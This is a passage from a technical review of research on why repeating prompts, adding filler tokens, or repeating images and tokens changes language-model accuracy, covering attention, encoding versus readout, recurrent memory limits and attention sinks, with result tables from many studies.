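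Adding filler dots also changed the answer position's attention. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, 15.8 percent of that attention went to the question when there was no filler. With filler, 3 to 4 percent went to the question and 13 to 18 percent went to the dots. The dots attended to the question, so much of the question's information reached the answer position through them.

To test whether the model uses what the dots hold, the researchers copied the keys and values at the filler positions from one problem's cache into another's. In one-fact addition with 100 dots, this raised the first problem's correct answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave it as its answer in 13 percent of cases. In two-fact addition, they replaced only the 12 positions where the logit lens had most often found the first number. This shifted the rank 93 percent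 as much as replacing all the positions did, while replacing the other 41 had little effect. So these dots hold specific results that influence the answer.

The researchers could also recover many of the hidden results without knowing them beforehand. They summed the logit-lens scores across layers and positions and took the two highest-ranking numbers. In the equation task, one of the two was the middle value of the chain in 82.1 percent of the problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. In two-fact addition, the top two were the right pair in only 35.2 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the top 50 tokens and guessed the numbers, it named both in 82.3 percent. It relied partly on words in the list, such as the names of elements, and named both in only 36.4 percent when given the numbers alone.

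The results on the equation task fit the limit on depth. Each value depends on the one before, but the chain is short enough for the model's layers. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. Fillers may help because the model can attempt the calculation at several positions and use whichever attempt succeeded, though the researchers did not test this directly.

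Fillers can apparently also help without computing anything about the question. Baherwani and colleagues measured Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy without worked examples. It was 57.3 percent with no filler, 60.9 percent with counting numbers as filler, and 60.7 percent when those numbers were blocked from attending to the question or anything else before them. They suggest that fillers may change how attention spreads over the other tokens, or shift positions in a way that happens to help. The gain was small and came from one model, but it means an improvement from fillers isn't proof of extra computation on the problem.

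### An image and a question, twice

Models that accept images usually process the image before the question, so under the causal mask no image token can attend to the question. *Replay Before You Reply* tested a method called Second-Look Prompting, which gives the model the image and the question, then repeats both in the same order. Every token in the second copy of the image can attend to the first copy of the question.

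The researchers tested 12 models on 12 benchmarks. Seven benchmarks require reasoning, such as solving maths problems from diagrams, and five mostly test perception, such as reading text in a picture. These are the average scores:

| Model | Image and question once | Image and question twice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
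| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.2 | 43.5 |

Every average rose, but by no more than 1.7 points. For nine of the models, the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 6.6 points, for Gemma-3-12B on maths problems with figures. In a separate test that asked models to draw a box around an object, six models lost 1.1 points on average, perhaps because two copies of an image make coordinates ambiguous.

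For the open models, repeating only the question added 0.3 points on average and repeating only the image after the question added 0.5. Repeating both added 0.8.

The researchers then replaced the second image with a plain white one. Compared with a prompt that repeated only the question, the white image added 1.6 points on the seven reasoning benchmarks for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 0.9 for Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. MiniCPM-o scored 1.1 points higher with the white image than with a real second copy of the original. Like the dots, the white image can only have helped by adding positions.

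### An answer that can read only the added block

To find out what these positions hold, the researchers designed a test they call the scratchpad probe, which does not involve training a classifier. The model processes the image, the question, an added block and then the word "Answer:". The researchers let "Answer:" attend only to the added block and itself, and take the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Any information about the image or the question that reaches "Answer:" must therefore come through the added block.

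The probe used 640 multiple-choice questions per model. The table shows accuracy gains, in percentage points, over a baseline in which "Answer:" could attend only to itself. The first column of figures gives the gains with no added block, when the answer can attend to the whole prompt.

| Model | Whole prompt | Copy of the image | White image | Noise image | Copy of the question | Dots | Spaces |
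|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +35.3 | +28.7 | +1.6 | +28.0 | +13.1 | +0.8 | +11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +39.4 | +34.1 | +2.2 | +33.4 | +33.1 | −0.9 | +32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +44.4 | +38.1 | −0.9 | +21.1 | +38.8 | +31.7 | +40.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | +37.2 | +30.2 | +32.0 | +30.5 | +23.8 | +0.6 | +22.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | +39.4 | +34.5 | +35.8 | +23.9 | +20.0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +33.8 | +34.8 | +34.8 | +33.2 | +30.9 | +31.1 | +29.2 |

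Adding a copy of the image recovered between 81 and 103 percent of the gain from repeating the whole prompt. The image doesn't contain the question or its answer options, so pixels alone can't account for this. When the researchers also prevented the added block from attending to the earlier image and question, accuracy fell to within 4.6 points of the baseline for every type of block. The second image's positions therefore hold information about the question that they picked up through attention. A white image worked about as well on three of the models, so the block can hold this information without any content of its own.

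White and yellow images had almost no effect on the three Qwen2.5-VL models. The researchers suspect this is because of how the models encode position. MiniCPM and Gemma add a position vector to every patch of an image before the first layer of the image encoder, so even blank patches differ from each other. Qwen2.5-VL uses position only to rotate the queries and keys. That changes the attention weights but not the values, so identical patches stay identical, as tokens do in a long run of one letter. A white image would then reach the language model as many copies of a single vector. Noise images, whose patches differ, worked on all three Qwen models.

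But identical tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a row of spaces also repeats one token and it produced the best result of any block on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The researchers note that text enters the model by a different path and may behave differently. They did not test the explanation by changing the tokens directly.

The probe forces the answer to use the added block, but an unrestricted model can attend to the original prompt instead, so a high probe score doesn't mean that the model normally uses the block. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, spaces gained 40.9 points in the probe. In normal use, putting the same spaces between two copies of the question changed the average over six benchmarks from 68.76 to 68.58.

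### Does written reasoning replace the second copy?

If a second copy mainly supplies extra computation, it should become redundant once the model can write out its reasoning, because every written token adds another column and more depth. The researchers tested this for text alone by giving Qwen2.5-32B each question from five benchmarks either once or twice. Repeating the question raised the average score by 3.09 points from 50.35 when the model answered directly, and by 0.67 points from 77.75 with the default prompt, which allows reasoning.

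Part of this apparent loss of nearly four fifths of the benefit is a ceiling effect. With reasoning allowed, the model already scored 95.60 on the school maths problems of GSM8K, which left little room to improve. Repetition added 0.08 points there, compared with 7.51 for direct answers. Of all the errors it could have corrected, repetition removed about 6 percent for direct answers and 3 percent with reasoning, so by that measure the benefit halved.

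There was no such drop with images. Repeating the image and the question gained Qwen2.5-VL-32B 1.3 points for direct answers and 1.4 with the default prompt. The newer Qwen3.8-27B still gained between 2.2 and 2.9 points at every level of reasoning effort, even when it wrote more than 4,200 tokens. After thousands of tokens of reasoning, the extra computation from a few hundred image positions can hardly explain the gain. The researchers' explanation is that the model forms its representations of the image before it processes the question, and the text it writes later can't change them, so only another copy of the image can provide new ones.

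### How much of the gain can extra computation explain?

Some of the gain from repeating an image comes from having more positions, and some comes from what those positions can attend to. The researchers compared several prompts on three models and six benchmarks. All the prompts start with the image, contain the question twice and end with the question, but they differ in what else they add and where:

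| Order of the prompt | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, question, question | 67.90 | 55.73 | 68.76 |
| Image, question, spaces, question | 67.93 | 55.86 | 68.58 |
| Image, question, white image, question | 68.49 | 56.08 | 68.76 |
| Image, image, question, question | 68.48 | 56.18 | 68.60 |
| Image, question, image, question | 68.79 | 56.64 | 69.75 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens and require the same prefill computation, but the second image can attend to the question only in the last row. Compared with the first row, putting both images before the question gave about 65 percent of the full gain on MiniCPM-o, about half on Gemma and none on Qwen. A white image gave about 66 percent, 38 percent and none, respectively. These shares are rough because the full gain was less than one point for each model and sampling error is not much smaller.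 Still, the two controls gave similar results, and on Qwen neither produced a gain that extra positions could explain.

Blocking attention in Qwen supports the same conclusion. On 447 logic problems, the model scored 59.28 percent with the full repetition and 56.82 percent when only the question was repeated. When the researchers stopped the second image from attending to the first image and question, the score was 55.93 percent, so the added positions didn't help without that access. The block may have disturbed the model in other ways, but the comparison of prompts with the same tokens doesn't have that problem.

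The size of the second image also seems to matter little. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 69.95 when the second image was shrunk to a quarter of its tokens and 69.75 when it was a full-size copy. Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.98 with the smaller image and 62.55 with the full-size one. If the benefit came from the number of extra tokens, removing three quarters of them should have reduced it.

A model may also have to learn to use the extra positions. A version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained on one image at a time scored 48.46 on the 12 benchmarks with a normal prompt and 47.69 with a doubled one. After 5,000 steps of training on doubled prompts, it reached 49.66, while the same training on normal prompts took it to 49.01. Doubling added the same number of positions before and after training, so extra computation may not help a model that hasn't learned to use it.

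For text, the case for extra computation is weaker. Padding with dots had no effect in the study where repetition did better in most comparisons. When Kukić and colleagues removed the causal mask from models that label words, most of the gain from repetition appeared without any added tokens. Extra computation alone could not have produced the result on sentences with a shared opening, because the second copy's representations of that opening depended on how the sentence ended. Extra computation may help on problems with several steps, where filler tokens alone doubled some scores.

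None of these studies compared fillers with repetition on the tasks where fillers work best. Brauer and colleagues did not test repeated questions, and Baherwani and colleagues name them as an extension of their work. In a 2025 post that both groups cite, Ryan Greenblatt reports that recent models improve at maths with either fillers or repeats of the problem. The equation task would suit a direct comparison, with worked examples in the same format and as many dots as the second copy has tokens. If the dots helped as much as the second copy, extra computation could explain the gain on such problems. Any advantage of the second copy over the dots would have to come from the repeated words.

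## Does repetition change what is encoded, or only what the answer can reach?

Repeating a text could improve an answer in two ways. It may improve the encoding, so that the second copy's token representations contain information missing from the first copy's. Or it may only improve the readout, the step in which the answer position draws information from earlier positions. The second copy is closer to the answer and provides another place to find each word, which could help even if its representations were no better.

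Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. As a simplification, suppose a model answers correctly only if it has encoded the relevant fact, with probability e, and the answer position then retrieves it, with probability r:

accuracy = e × r

If repetition raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60, either e or r may have risen from 0.50 to 0.75 while the other stayed at 0.80. To find out which, researchers have to measure one of them directly or hold it constant. Prompts with an image are useful for this, because the causal mask determines whether the image's representations can depend on the question.

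### A question before the image

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* that models usually do worse when the question comes before the image than when it comes after. Image tokens can attend to the question only when it comes first, which could let the model encode the details that matter. The researchers tested five open models on NaturalBench, which has 1,900 groups of two images and two questions. A group counts as correct only if the model gets all four combinations right.

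| Model | Question, image | Image, question | Question, image, question | Image, question, image, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.350 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.102 | 0.277 | 0.191 | 0.276 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.276 | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.123 | 0.120 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.232 | 0.226 | 0.253 | 0.255 |

The first two columns use the same tokens in a different order. LLaVA scored zero with the question first because it answered "Yes" to everything. It has no score in the last column because it accepts only one image. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, independently found the same effect in three models, with gaps of about 6 to 26 percentage points.

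Putting the question first changed the image's representations. Abhinandan and colleagues compared each image token's layer-18 representation with the one produced when the model received the image alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.86 with the question first and 0.91 with the question last. A question that comes after the image can't affect the image's representations, so the 0.91 reflects only the effect of the system prompt, a standard instruction that comes before the image in both orders.

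Much of the change seems to depend little on which question the model received. In a test on a single picture of a living room with football on the television and a sleeping cat, researchers asked the model about either the sport or the cat. The two questions shifted the image's representations in nearly the same direction, and only about 5 percent of the shift was specific to one question.

The logit lens did show some effect of the question's content. For another picture, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, and image patches that otherwise decoded to "boy" and "running" decoded to "chase" and "ahead". The researchers describe this as better perception, but the patches may have picked up the question's words without representing the picture more accurately. A probe trained to tell from the patches who is chasing whom would be a better test.

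### Blocking the answer's access

Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the image well when the question comes first but fails to access the question when it answers. In this order, a typical image puts about 2,300 tokens between the question and the answer. The answer position's attention to the question peaked at 0.068, compared with 0.148 when the question came last. These averages come from 150 cases that the model got right only with the question last, so they may overstate the usual difference.

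The researchers tested the explanation with an attention knockout on 250 yes/no examples that they did not select by outcome. In all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked the answer position from attending to the question, the image or a random stretch of text. The table shows the change in accuracy:

| What the answer position can't attend to | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
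| The image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

Blocking attention to the question hurt performance only when the question came last, with a loss of 14 of the 250 answers, and blocking attention to the image hurt performance only when the question came first, with a loss of 24. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is good evidence that the answer position reads from different places in the two orders, because a general disturbance from blocking attention would not produce it.

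The loss of 0.056 doesn't measure everything the question contributes, because the instruction to answer yes or no comes after the question and can still pass on the question's content.

Information from the image can also reach the answer indirectly. When the question came last, blocking the answer's direct access to the image did not reduce performance, even though the benchmark pairs each question with two images to make sure the image matters. The information probably reached the answer through the question tokens, which can attend to the image when they come after it.

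Moving the question after the image brings it closer to the answer, but also lets the question's representations include information from the image, so both readout and encoding change. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that the problem lies "entirely in access". Ok and Lee's multiple-choice results also suggest that encoding matters, since their models did better when the answer options could attend to the passage.

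Two other results suggest that distance from the answer isn't the whole problem. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 tokens, the gap between the two orders was still 0.05, compared with 0.08 at 324 tokens. A prompt ordered question, image, question, image also scored 0.354, as high as the order with the question last, even though a full image separates its last question from the answer. That question can attend to the first image, which may matter more than being next to the answer.

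The knockout shows where the model reads from, but its sample also has a weakness, because the question's position hardly affected accuracy there. Accuracy on the 250 examples was 57.6 percent with the question first and 58.8 percent with it last, a difference of three answers. On the full benchmark, the same model got 75.3 percent of individual answers right with the question first and 79.2 percent with it last.

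Gupta and Gandelsman instead used activation patching, inserting hidden states from a run with the image first into a run with the question first. Patching early layers had almost no effect, but patching a narrow band of middle layers restored accuracy. This shows at what depth the difference between the two runs affects accuracy. It doesn't separate encoding from readout, because by the middle layers a hidden state can contain both what the model encoded at that position and information it has already read from other positions.

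Training InternVL2-8B for a few steps on each test question, so that its question-first answer matched its image-first answer, raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 35.5 to 61.5 percent. Training only layers 5 to 9 worked nearly as well as training only layers 16 to 20, with gains of 25.2 and 26.2 points, so the result gives little support to the idea that the problem is confined to a few layers.

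### What the repeated question and the repeated image add

Repeating the question after the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 0.270 to 0.350. The gain must come from the second question, which is closer to the answer and can attend to the image. The image's representations are identical in both prompts because the same tokens come before the image, and their measured similarity was 1.000.

Other kinds of extra tokens helped much less than the full second question. Padding the question-first prompt with 5 to 120 tokens left the score at about 0.266, and adding one or two more copies of the image raised it only to about 0.28. Replacing the full second question with a short cue gave 0.292.

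A fair test of whether the first question's effect on the image is useful is to compare against the prompt that has the question only at the end. Adding the earlier question made almost no difference on NaturalBench (0.351 and 0.350). It raised the score from 0.318 to 0.375 on Winoground, which requires matching images to captions made of the same words in a different order. On 2,000 questions with free-form answers, it lowered the score from 0.834 to 0.821.

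Adding the earlier question lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's NaturalBench score from 0.277 to 0.191. The later question was still right next to the answer, so distance can't explain the drop. Either the changed image representations were worse for this model or the extra question disrupted it in some other way. This counts against the researchers' claim that the earlier question's effect on the image is benign.

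Repeating both the image and the question, as in Second-Look Prompting, gave Qwen3-VL-8B its best score, 0.374. That is 0.024 higher than repeating only the question, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.016) that could come from better representations of the second image. But the same tokens in the order question, image, question, image scored 0.354, even though the second image can also attend to the question and the first image in that order. The researchers think this is because the models were trained with the image before the question.

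The second question adds about 1 percent to the length of the prompt, whereas repeating the image as well nearly doubles it.

Gemma-3-27B is the exception, with scores of 0.232 and 0.226 that don't differ significantly. It is the largest of the five models and the only one whose image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, so either property could be the reason. Repetition still raised its Winoground score, from 0.208 with the question last to 0.253 with the question repeated and 0.318 with both repeated.

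These gains can't come from fixing a bad order, because the order of the question made no difference to Gemma. Repeating the image also can't have helped by letting image tokens attend to later parts of the picture, because Gemma's image tokens could already do that. Still, adding the second image raised Gemma's Winoground score by 0.065, compared with 0.028 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Repeating only the surprising tokens

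If repetition works by rebuilding the whole text with better representations, a few repeated words should be a poor substitute. Widjaja and colleagues developed a method, PartRep, that repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from the text before them. They measure this by the negative log-likelihood:

NLL(tᵢ) = −log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A token to which the model assigned probability 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one to which it assigned 0.01 scores about 4.6. Computing these scores exactly takes a full pass through the model, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the highest-scoring tokens from the representations at layer 18. The method then adds the top 15 percent of tokens to the end of the prompt, after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens:". For a question about farmers who hunt the hawks that eat their chickens, the added words included "chickens", "prey",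 "hunted" and "mice".

On Qwen2.5-3B, PartRep averaged 68.3 over seven benchmarks. It kept 1.4 points of full repetition's 1.6-point gain while using 59.4 percent of full repetition's cache and 79.0 percent of its prefill computation.

This seems to favour readout, because a list of loose words puts important words near the answer without rebuilding the sentences. Introducing the list with an instruction to pay attention worked better than adding the tokens with no introduction, so part of the effect may come from telling the model what to look for.

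But each added token comes after the whole prompt, so it can also have a better representation than the original. For example, "mice" in the list can attend to the question about what happens once the hawks are gone. Full repetition would give "mice" the same access, and the list may leave out words that gain little from that access. Random and easily predicted tokens helped much less than surprising ones, which rules out extra length as the main cause but is compatible with either explanation.

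Keeping more of the text around each selected token also helped. Llama 3.2-3B's tokens are often fragments of words. The model scored 61.5 percent on the ARC science questions when PartRep repeated single tokens, 64.6 percent with whole words, and 66.0 percent with one neighbouring word on each side. A word fragment may not help the model find the original text as well, but it also gives the model less to build a useful representation from.

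One of the comparison methods separates the two explanations more directly. The model processes both copies, and the researchers then delete the first copy's keys and values from the cache before the model answers. The second copy keeps the representations that it formed with access to the first, but the answer can no longer read the first copy. These are the changes from a single copy, in percentage points:

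| Benchmark | Two copies | PartRep | Two copies, first one deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +3.0 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | +1.4 | +1.2 | −7.0 |
| MMLU | −2.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| MedQA | +3.5 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| SciQ | +2.6 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.5 | 0.0 | −5.8 |
| GSM8K | +3.1 | +1.3 | −7.6 |

On MedQA, the second copy alone kept nearly the whole gain from repetition, and on ARC it kept half. Better encoding could explain those results. But on OpenBookQA, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, the second copy alone did much worse than an ordinary single copy, which shouldn't happen if the second copy contained everything a single copy does and more.

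The model may depend on reading both copies, but deleting the first copy may also hurt performance by removing the first few tokens of the input, which language models often attend to heavily. A cleaner test would keep those tokens and delete the rest of the first copy. The effect of deletion also varied by model. On MMLU, Gemma 4-E4B did slightly better with the first copy deleted (74.5) than with either one copy or two.

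Leviathan and colleagues proposed this deletion for future work as a way to save memory. Given these results, it would be unsafe to adopt without testing it on the intended task.

### Models with a fixed memory

In a Transformer, the answer can still read the first copy from the key-value cache, however long the text is. Recurrent models have only a memory of fixed size. In the simplest form of linear attention, the memory is a matrix S that the model updates at each token t and then reads with a query:

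Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

A recurrent model stores all tokens in the same matrix, so new ones interfere with old ones. Many designs also erase or fade old content. The model therefore has to select what to keep while it reads.

*Just read twice* gives the example of a long article about Galileo and a question about when he moved to Florence. If the question comes first, the model needs to keep only one fact, but if the article comes first, it has to keep every fact it might be asked about. When the prompt contains the article and the question twice, the model has already seen the question when it reads the article again. Repetition then changes what the memory stores, and no readout could recover a fact the model has already discarded.

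The paper analyses this using set disjointness. The model receives set A, then set B, and has to decide whether they share an element. Suppose two different sets of the same size, A and A′, leave the memory in the same state. Then some element x is in A but not in A′. If B contains only x, the correct answers differ, but the model must give the same answer in both cases because its memory and the rest of the input are the same.

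Every possible A therefore needs its own memory state. With 2,048 possible elements, distinguishing all sets of 4 requires about 39 bits of memory, and distinguishing all sets of 256 requires about 1,100. A model can use less memory if the smaller set comes first.

With the input A, B, A, B, the order no longer matters as much. If B is the smaller set, the model can store B on the first pass and check A against it when A appears again. The paper proves that with p copies the memory must still be at least on the order of

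min(|A|, |B|) / p

bits, compared with max(|A|, |B|) for one copy in the worst order. It also proves that a variant of Based, a recurrent architecture, can solve the problem with two copies and memory proportional to the smaller set. This doesn't hold for every design. Gated convolutions, another alternative to attention, still need memory that grows with the larger set.

### How much of the gain comes from memory?

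*Just read twice* reports that repeating the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 ± 1.3 points across 16 models on six tasks that require finding information in documents. It describes all 16 models as recurrent, but its results table includes two Transformers, which are counted in the average. The 14 recurrent models gained 11.3 points on average, and the two Transformers gained 9.3.

The Transformers don't have to discard anything, so limited memory can't explain their gain. If whatever helped them also helped the recurrent models, memory may account for only a small part of the recurrent models' 11-point gain. A shortage of memory should also matter more for longer texts, but the recurrent models' largest average gain was 18.3 points on SQuAD, whose documents average about 150 tokens. They gained 13.9 points on FDA, a set of medical device reports cut to 1,000 tokens.

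A recurrent model can also be trained to process the prompt in both directions before it generates anything. A version with 360 million parameters averaged 42.9 percent, compared with 29.2 for the ordinary Based model and 43.4 for a Transformer. Better encoding of the prompt can therefore help a lot, although this model also had an additional training objective and received short documents twice on some tasks.

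Repetition is at least computationally practical for recurrent models. For inputs of 32,768 tokens, the recurrent model Based processed a doubled prompt in 9.0 milliseconds, while an optimised form of standard attention took 107.8 milliseconds for a single copy.

More recent work suggests that memory size was not the main limit. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small linear-attention models to memorise random pairs of tokens and recall one from the other. The models could recall roughly one pair for every 32 entries in the memory. The researchers then trained a single layer with as much memory as one layer of their language models. It recalled 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs it was given in about 16,000 tokens.

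Ordinary training didn't teach DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, to use its memory capacity to copy long texts. When a text of 2,048 tokens appeared twice, DeltaNet correctly predicted 56 percent of the second copy's tokens, while a standard Transformer predicted 95.4 percent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was about 50 percent, hardly better than without the first copy. After training on copying, it reached 99.8 percent with the same memory size, but this training also reduced its accuracy on ordinary text from 49.4 to 22.4 percent.

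A gentler approach repeated some sentences within ordinary training texts. Tokens that complete a rare word pair from earlier in the same text make up only 1.7 percent of normal training data, so normal training does little to teach recall. Repeating sentences at a rate of 10 percent raised this share to 2.86 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto combined the repetition with extra weight on tokens that are easier to predict from distant context. Over the last fifth of training, this combination improved fact extraction from documents by 18.5 points on average and question answering by 5.2, but slightly worsened prediction of ordinary text.

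These results change the explanation for why recurrent models benefit from reading a prompt twice. The set-disjointness argument still holds as a limit for long enough inputs, but at a thousand tokens the models probably had enough memory and had not learned to store and retrieve information well. However, a single layer trained only to recall pairs has nothing else to store, so the test may overestimate a language model's spare capacity. Comparing the gain from a repeated prompt before and after recall training would show how much of that gain comes from compensating for poor storage and retrieval.

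## What happens when the same text is repeated many times?

Most of the experiments so far used two copies of a text. Dozens or thousands of copies can have quite different effects, depending on whether the repeated text is a single token, a word or passage, or a claim about the right answer.

### One token in a long run

In a long string of 1s, only position distinguishes one 1 from another. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a text ending in such repeats with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that as the text gets longer, the final representations at the ends of the two versions become arbitrarily close, which they call representational collapse. At some length the difference becomes too small for the computer's number format to store, so the model must respond to both versions in the same way.

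The cause is that attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has m other tokens followed by r ones, and a head gives every token equal weight. The ones then receive r/(m + r) of the attention, and adding another 1 raises their share by

m / [(m + r)(m + r + 1)]

With 20 other tokens, the eleventh 1 raises the share by about 0.02, while the thousand-and-first raises it by about 0.00002. Many models use a 16-bit format called bf16, in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the smaller change would be lost to rounding.

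The proof assumes that the token vectors are bounded and that both versions end in the same token. Each layer adds to the vector already at a position, so different last tokens could keep the representations apart. The proof also assumes that the effect of position on attention fades to zero with distance. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Under RoPE, the effect of distance oscillates and need not fade, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these models.

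The collapse still happens in practice. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE, a string of 1s and the same string with one more 1. At a length of about 50, the difference between the final representations was close to the limit of numerical precision. With random digits before the repeated 1s, the difference also shrank, but more slowly. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart because it broke up the run.

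The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first. The researchers attribute this error to the causal mask, which lets information from an early token reach the end of the prompt through many later positions, while information from the last token has far fewer routes. The collapse theorem doesn't explain the error, because the strings the model confused end in different digits.

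### Why a long run resembles the start of a text

When a prompt asks a model to keep repeating one word, the model sometimes stops after a while and writes unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to the attention sink, the first token, which receives far more attention than its content warrants. Sinks are normally useful because they absorb a head's attention when no other token is relevant.

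In Llama 2, the model creates the sink in two steps. Heads in the first layer attend mostly to tokens other than the current one, but the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, which gives it a recognisably different vector. In the next layer, a few "sink neurons" in the feed-forward network respond to that difference and add very large values to the vector. Later layers then attend heavily to that position.

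A long run of one token produces the same signal. Suppose a head gives a share p of its attention to the text before the run and the rest to the run itself, where every token has the same value vector v. Its output is

p · (average value of the earlier text) + (1 − p) · v

As the run grows, the share of attention on the text before it shrinks towards zero, and the attention output approaches the repeated token's value vector. The same token at the start of a text would produce that vector too, because it attends only to itself. The first layer's output is therefore nearly the same for a late token in the run as for a first token, and the sink neurons respond to both. Yona and colleagues proved that the last token's representation converges to that of the same token on its own.

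The number of repeats needed to create these false sinks varied widely:

| Model | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 |

Switching off the sink neurons greatly reduced the unusually large vectors, both at the true first token and in the run, so the same neurons produce them in both places. But some words never created sinks in Llama 2, however often the researchers repeated them, and the first-layer behaviour described above was specific to that model. Long runs have also led some models to output text memorised from their training data, although it is unclear how the sinks cause this.

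The researchers' patch leaves the true first token alone and copies the sink neuron's activity at the second token, where there is normally no sink, to all later positions. In the researchers' examples, patched models went on repeating the word as instructed. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each of five standard benchmarks, and LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness, though the researchers call the effect on the benchmarks negligible. The patch also can't restore a count the model has already lost, because it removes only the false sinks.

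### A repeated word and a new sentence

Repeating a word usually makes a model more likely to predict that word next. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, tested whether this still holds after the start of a new sentence. The prompt repeated a noun up to 30 times, then continued with a phrase such as "The word I keep thinking about is". The test covered 13 models, 11 with a causal mask and 2 without.

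Directly after the repeated block, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20. Wang checked this on only three of the models. After the new phrase, the probability typically rose at first and then fell. These are the average probabilities for some of the models:

| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability at 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
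| ModernBERT-base (no causal mask) | 3 | 0.668 | 0.372 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

The paper reports a drop in all 13 models, but its main measure can't show anything else. For each noun, it calculates

(highest probability − probability at 30 copies) / highest probability

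The highest probability can come from any number of copies tested, including 30, so the measured drop is never negative. Even if the probability only fluctuated at random, 30 copies would give the highest of the six values just one time in six, so most nouns would show a drop.

The average curves are better evidence, and they show that the decline is common but not universal. With the phrase above, they peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. But the wording matters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was highest at 30 copies with each of the four other phrases. In tests in Spanish, Chinese, German and French, 30 of 42 average curves peaked early.

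To find the cause, Wang replaced the 30 copies with other blocks and measured the noun's probability after the same phrase:

| Block before the phrase | ModernBERT-large | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun 30 times | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| The noun 3 times | 0.294 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.027 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30 random nouns | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
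| 30 words related to the noun | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| "table" 30 times | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Wang concludes that exact repetition of the noun causes the rise and fall. The table supports this for the rise, because only blocks containing the noun made it at all likely. The evidence for the fall is weaker. The last four blocks don't contain the noun, so they can't show whether 27 further copies make it less likely than 27 other words would. A block with three copies of the noun and 27 unrelated words would test that. In a smaller experiment, the prompt stated the answer and then added a growing block. Copies of the answer produced the rise and fall in three of four models, but unrelated words did not, which makes length alone a less likely cause.

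In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the noun's probability fell by about half between three and 30 copies, while the share of last-layer attention that went to the repeated block grew from 0.11 to 0.47. The fall therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of attention to the copies. It also doesn't require a phrase that invites a new word, since the average probability usually fell even after phrases such as "The word repeated above is". Although 30 copies did worse than a smaller number, they still did far better than none.

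### Base models, chat models and people

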